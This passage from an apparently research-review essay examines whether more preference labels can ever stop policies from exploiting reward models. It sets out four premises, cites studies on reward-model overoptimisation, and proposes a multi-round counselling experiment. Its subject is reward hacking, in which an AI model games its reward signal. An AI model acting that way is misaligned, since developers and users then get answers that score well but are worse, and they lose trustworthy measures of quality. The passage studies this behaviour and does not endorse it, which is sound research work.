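The change in the faults suggests that the new comparisons taught the reward model something. But other errors may have been preserved, because the researchers required each preferred answer to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If that model overrated a habit not yet on the list, answers with that habit were more likely to enter the new data as examples of good behaviour. The psychologists whose judgements had trained the original model did not judge the new pairs. The experiment therefore shows that one round of correction by this method was not enough, but better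 labels or more rounds might still work.

### Whether more data can ever be enough

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new ways to exploit a reward model after each correction. Yao and colleagues cite a stronger claim by Wang and Huang, who describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that can't be corrected like an ordinary bug. Yao and colleagues found that exploitation decreased with larger models and better rewards but never disappeared. Those results fit Wang and Huang's claim, but they would also fit if hacking were correctable and the corrections were incomplete.

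To conclude that more data can never suffice, one has to accept four premises:

1. Labels cover only a small part of what a policy could do.
2. The reward model is badly wrong about some of the rest.
3. Training finds these errors, and they do more harm than the rest of the reward does good.
4. Correcting the errors exposes others that are just as harmful.

Few people would dispute that labels cover only a small part of possible behaviour. What follows depends on how much the labels reveal about everything else. Aouad and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which they reveal nothing, because the true reward of each answer is independent of the others. A policy can then improve only by choosing among labelled answers that suit the prompt. The average improvement is at most

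σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a typical prompt. If *p* × M is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ, and if it is a million, the limit is 5.4σ. More data raises the limit even in this extreme case, though more and more slowly.

Pretraining makes the real situation better than this. It helped LLaMA-30B generalize from judging Python to judging US history, but on some puzzles the model still preferred tempting wrong answers. Pretraining reduces the average error without ruling out bad errors, so the second premise is still plausible for current reward models.

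The third premise holds only when optimisation goes far enough. Gao and colleagues found that policies improved before they got worse, and a KL penalty or early stopping can end training before the harm exceeds the benefit. The frozen critic that judged maths answers supported further training on familiar problems without a collapse. A developer who needs only a modest improvement may be able to use a reward model with serious errors, as long as somebody measures true quality often enough to know when to stop.

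The evidence conflicts most on the fourth premise. The retrained counselling reward model supports it, because new faults replaced the old ones. But Wolf and colleagues found that the harm from heavy optimisation shrank over four rounds of new labels, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking in Atari games only when the reward model stopped receiving labels. The source of the labels may matter more than their number. Those experiments took their labels from the true reward or from people who watched the agent play, whereas the counselling experiment used a list of known faults and the old reward model's scores.

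Aouad and colleagues cite another paper by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that, apart from trivial cases, a learned reward is completely unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No finite set of labels is likely to achieve that. This doesn't settle the question in favour of "never", because most developers only need the policy they train to end up better than the one they started with. Complete unhackability is a stricter standard that covers every policy an agent could adopt, including many that training would never reach.

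More labels from the same biased evaluators, or on the same unconnected pairs, would still be useless. To test the broader claim, researchers could repeat the counselling experiment for several rounds, with psychologists judging the newest policy's answers each time. If the benchmark score peaked later and higher in each round, the fourth premise would be wrong for that task. If the decline stayed as steep while the faults kept changing, the case for "never" would be much stronger.
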